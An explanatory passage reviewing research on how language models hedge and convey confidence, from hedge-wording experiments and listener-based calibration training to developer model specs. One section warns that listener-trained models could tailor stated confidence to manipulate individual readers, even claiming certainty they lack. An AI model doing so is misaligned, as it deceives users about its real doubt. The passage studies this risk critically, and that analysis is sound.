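The best direct comparison of personal and impersonal hedges is in *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024). In this study, 404 people answered eight yes-or-no medical questions that most people can't answer unaided, and everyone was free to search the web. One group had no AI. The other three saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, adapted from real answers by Microsoft's Copilot, and half of these were wrong. One of these three groups saw no hedges. The other two saw hedges on a randomly chosen half of the answers. One group's hedges were in the first person, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and the other's were impersonal, such as "It's not clear, but it seems".

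| | AI, no hedges | AI, first-person hedges | AI, impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Answered correctly | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Willingness to use the system (1 to 5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |

First-person hedges significantly reduced agreement with the AI and raised accuracy. Impersonal hedges also reduced agreement and raised accuracy, but not significantly. When Kim and colleagues compared the two kinds directly, they found no significant difference in agreement or accuracy, so the results don't show that only first-person hedges work. Agreement even fell more in the impersonal group, from 84.7% for plain answers to 70.9% for hedged ones, than in the first-person group, where it fell from 79.5% to 73.4%.

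Because the hedges were random, they couldn't help anyone tell right answers from wrong ones. People in the first-person group did nearly as well on the answers without a hedge (73.6% correct) as on those with one (75.7%). The hedges probably worked mostly as a general warning that the system was unreliable, which is useful when the system is wrong half the time.

With a better system, the same warnings could do harm. When the AI was right, an impersonal hedge lowered people's accuracy from 94.8% to 83.1%, and when it was wrong, the hedge raised their accuracy from 32.8% to 48.0%. At those rates, adding impersonal hedges at random helps only if the system is right less than about 57% of the time. First-person hedges lowered accuracy less on right answers (from 92.2% to 89.2%) and raised it less on wrong ones (from 43.6% to 52.0%), so their break-even point is about 74%. These figures are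 rough and come from an exploratory analysis, but a model that is right 90% of the time would probably make its readers less accurate by hedging at random. To help them, it has to hedge the answers that are more likely to be wrong.

Kim and colleagues also asked people why they thought the system expressed uncertainty. Of those who had seen first-person hedges, 20.7% pointed to the AI's own limitations, compared with 7.4% of those who had seen impersonal ones. The pronoun made some difference, but 41.3% of the first-person group still blamed conflicting or unreliable information or the difficulty of the question. A few people suspected that the system was avoiding liability or trying to seem human. A developer who wants readers to know the source of the doubt can't rely only on the choice between "I" and "it".

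Microsoft gives designers the first-person hedges from this experiment as an example, but warns that measures against overreliance can backfire and need testing with a system's actual users.

### What people think a model knows

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how well language models convey their confidence to readers. They showed people answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. The models' token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78. Estimates from readers who saw the models' ordinary explanations had an AUROC of only 0.59 to 0.60, and these readers generally overestimated the models' accuracy.

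Steyvers and colleagues then had the models write versions that opened with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", at three lengths. Readers gave higher ratings to versions with more confident openings and to longer versions, but the long explanations didn't help them spot errors. The AUROC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for a single sentence containing only the answer and the hedge.

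Steyvers and colleagues examined what well-placed hedges would do by keeping only the ratings where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In this subset, readers were better calibrated and better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But the researchers selected these ratings after the experiment, so nobody had used a model that hedged this way throughout. People might respond differently once they had learned to rely on it.

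Readers' own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't improve, even in this subset. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right 39% of the time on the same questions. The hedges helped them recognize when to be suspicious, but they had only their own knowledge to fall back on. Kim and colleagues' participants could search the web, and more of them did so when they saw a first-person hedge (34.1%, versus 23.0% for plain answers). A hedge is therefore more useful if it also includes where to look.

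Readers may also treat an answer without a hedge much like a claim of certainty. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people the openings of answers to difficult questions about capital cities and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. People relied on plain openings such as "The answer is" nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on openings like "I'm certain it's". When the opening was hedged, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time.

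In a 50-round game, other groups of 25 players learned after each round whether they had been right to rely on the AI. One group's AI gave five wrong answers with great confidence during the first 20 rounds. That group's scores stayed lower in the later rounds, even though the AI's hedges were accurate by then. The groups were small, but the result suggests that a few confident errors can make accurate hedges less useful afterwards.

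### Judging words by the beliefs they leave behind

If readers misread hedges, a developer could train the model on what readers end up believing. On this listener-based view, a good expression of doubt leaves the reader with well-calibrated beliefs. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) takes this approach. The model writes a passage that includes statements of confidence, and a simulated reader uses it to assign probabilities to answers to related questions. A scoring rule then rewards the model more when the reader's probabilities are more accurate.

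*LACIE* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) uses a simpler decision, in which a listener model accepts or rejects each answer according to how confident it sounds. Training favours right answers that the listener accepts and wrong answers that it rejects. When people replaced the listener model, they accepted 47% fewer wrong answers from the trained model than from the original, and about as many right ones.

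The listener-based view and faithfulness both judge words by how readers take them, since decisiveness is defined by a reader's judgement. They differ over what the reader's belief should match. In the lighthouse example, the reader should end up at 0.70 under faithfulness, matching the model's internal confidence, but at 0.55 under training on right and wrong answers, matching the model's chance of being right. When a model gives the same wrong year 20 times out of 20, listener-based training would favour a hedge and the faithfulness score would penalise it.

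A deeper conflict arises because readers' confidence also depends on things other than the doubt a model expresses. Longer explanations make people more confident, so a model trained to leave the reader at 0.55 confidence would have to hedge more in a long answer than in a short one, even if its internal confidence and its chance of being right were the same. It would also have to sound less sure to a trusting reader than to a sceptical one, and might have to write "I'm certain it was 1926" to bring a very sceptical reader up to 0.55.

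At that point the hedge is being used to manage the reader rather than to report doubt. It also fails when someone forwards the answer to a person who trusts such answers more or less than the original reader did. Developers could avoid the worst of this by training the model with a wide mix of readers and never adjusting its stated confidence to the individual. The model would then learn what hedges mean to people in general, which it needs to know on any of these views.

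### What developers ask of their models

Developers' written rules combine several of these targets. In its January 2026 constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave, Anthropic asks Claude to be calibrated and to be open about its own confidence. Calibration concerns the chance of being right, while openness is closer to faithfulness. The two requests conflict on questions that Claude consistently gets wrong, because calibration calls for a hedge and openness doesn't.

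OpenAI's Model Spec, which plays a similar role for its models, put more weight on the reader in its 2025 versions. Under those versions, the assistant was supposed to express uncertainty when doing so would, or should, change what the user does. By that rule, the model should warn the mason about to carve 1926 into a plaque but perhaps not someone playing a pub quiz, even though it is equally unsure of the date in both cases.

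The Model Spec also ranked the possible outcomes, with a confident right answer first, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. This ranking depends on whether the answer is true, which suggests that expressed doubt should track the chance of being right. It doesn't settle how to handle the lighthouse question, because a hedged "1926" has a 55% chance of being better than no answer and a 45% chance of being worse, and the ranking doesn't specify how much worse. Yona and colleagues regard a hedged wrong answer as a useful hypothesis, so they would presumably object to ranking it below no answer.

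### The objection that people want decisive answers

Hedges may put people off. Raters tend to prefer unhedged statements, and in Kim and colleagues' experiment first-person hedges made people less willing to use the system, even though they got more answers right. A company that tracks how often customers return might therefore drop the hedges. The evidence is mixed, though, since people in the MetaFaith study usually preferred the better-hedged answers.

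Yona and colleagues reply that hedging need not be intrusive. In a long answer, a model can express doubt about a single date or line of code and state the rest plainly. This is also more useful than a general caveat. A reader who sees "I'm unsure of the year 1926" on a page about Skerrin Head can check that one date, instead of having to check the whole page because "some details may be inaccurate."

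When a model flags individual claims as doubtful, readers may take the unflagged ones as certain. Suppose a model flags one of the ten claims on a page and is 90% likely to be right about each of the other nine. If the errors are independent, there is only about a 39% chance that all nine are right. The model should therefore leave a claim unflagged only when it is very likely to be right, or tell the reader roughly how likely an unflagged claim is to be right.

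### Should models name the source of their doubt?

Yona and colleagues argue that readers need more than a single level of confidence. A model may be uncertain because the question is ambiguous, because it lacks knowledge, or because it is unclear how it should behave. They want the model to identify which applies and word its doubt to match, such as "It depends on what you meant" or "I do not recall". Doubt about how to behave is easy to overlook. If a model hedges about the dose of a medicine because its developers want it to be careful with medical advice, a reader may wrongly conclude that the dose is uncertain.

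The proposal has a good case behind it, since each source of doubt calls for a different next step and readers are bad at guessing the source from a bare hedge. But naming the wrong source can be worse than naming none. A reader told "Historians disagree about the year" would be less likely to look for the log than one told "I'm not sure." Current models may often make this mistake. The ones that Ling and colleagues tested nearly always attributed their abstentions to the question, although every question had a definite answer.

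The three phrases also need different evidence. A model can base "I'm not sure" on its internal confidence, but "historians disagree" is a claim about other people. If a model's verdict on the electric lamp changes from one conversation to the next, that isn't evidence about what historians think. The model should report a disagreement only if it can describe the positions or point to people who hold them. Otherwise, "I don't know whether historians have settled this" is more accurate.

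Developers could test whether a model identifies the right source of its doubt by supplying the missing information. Pasting the keeper's log into the conversation should remove "I'm not sure" from an answer about the date. Adding "I mean the engineer" should remove "it depends on what you mean" from an answer about who built the lighthouse. Neither addition should remove "historians disagree" from an answer about whether the change was a mistake. If "it depends on what you mean" remains after the user has explained, the doubt probably had another source, and a plain "I don't know" would have served the reader better.
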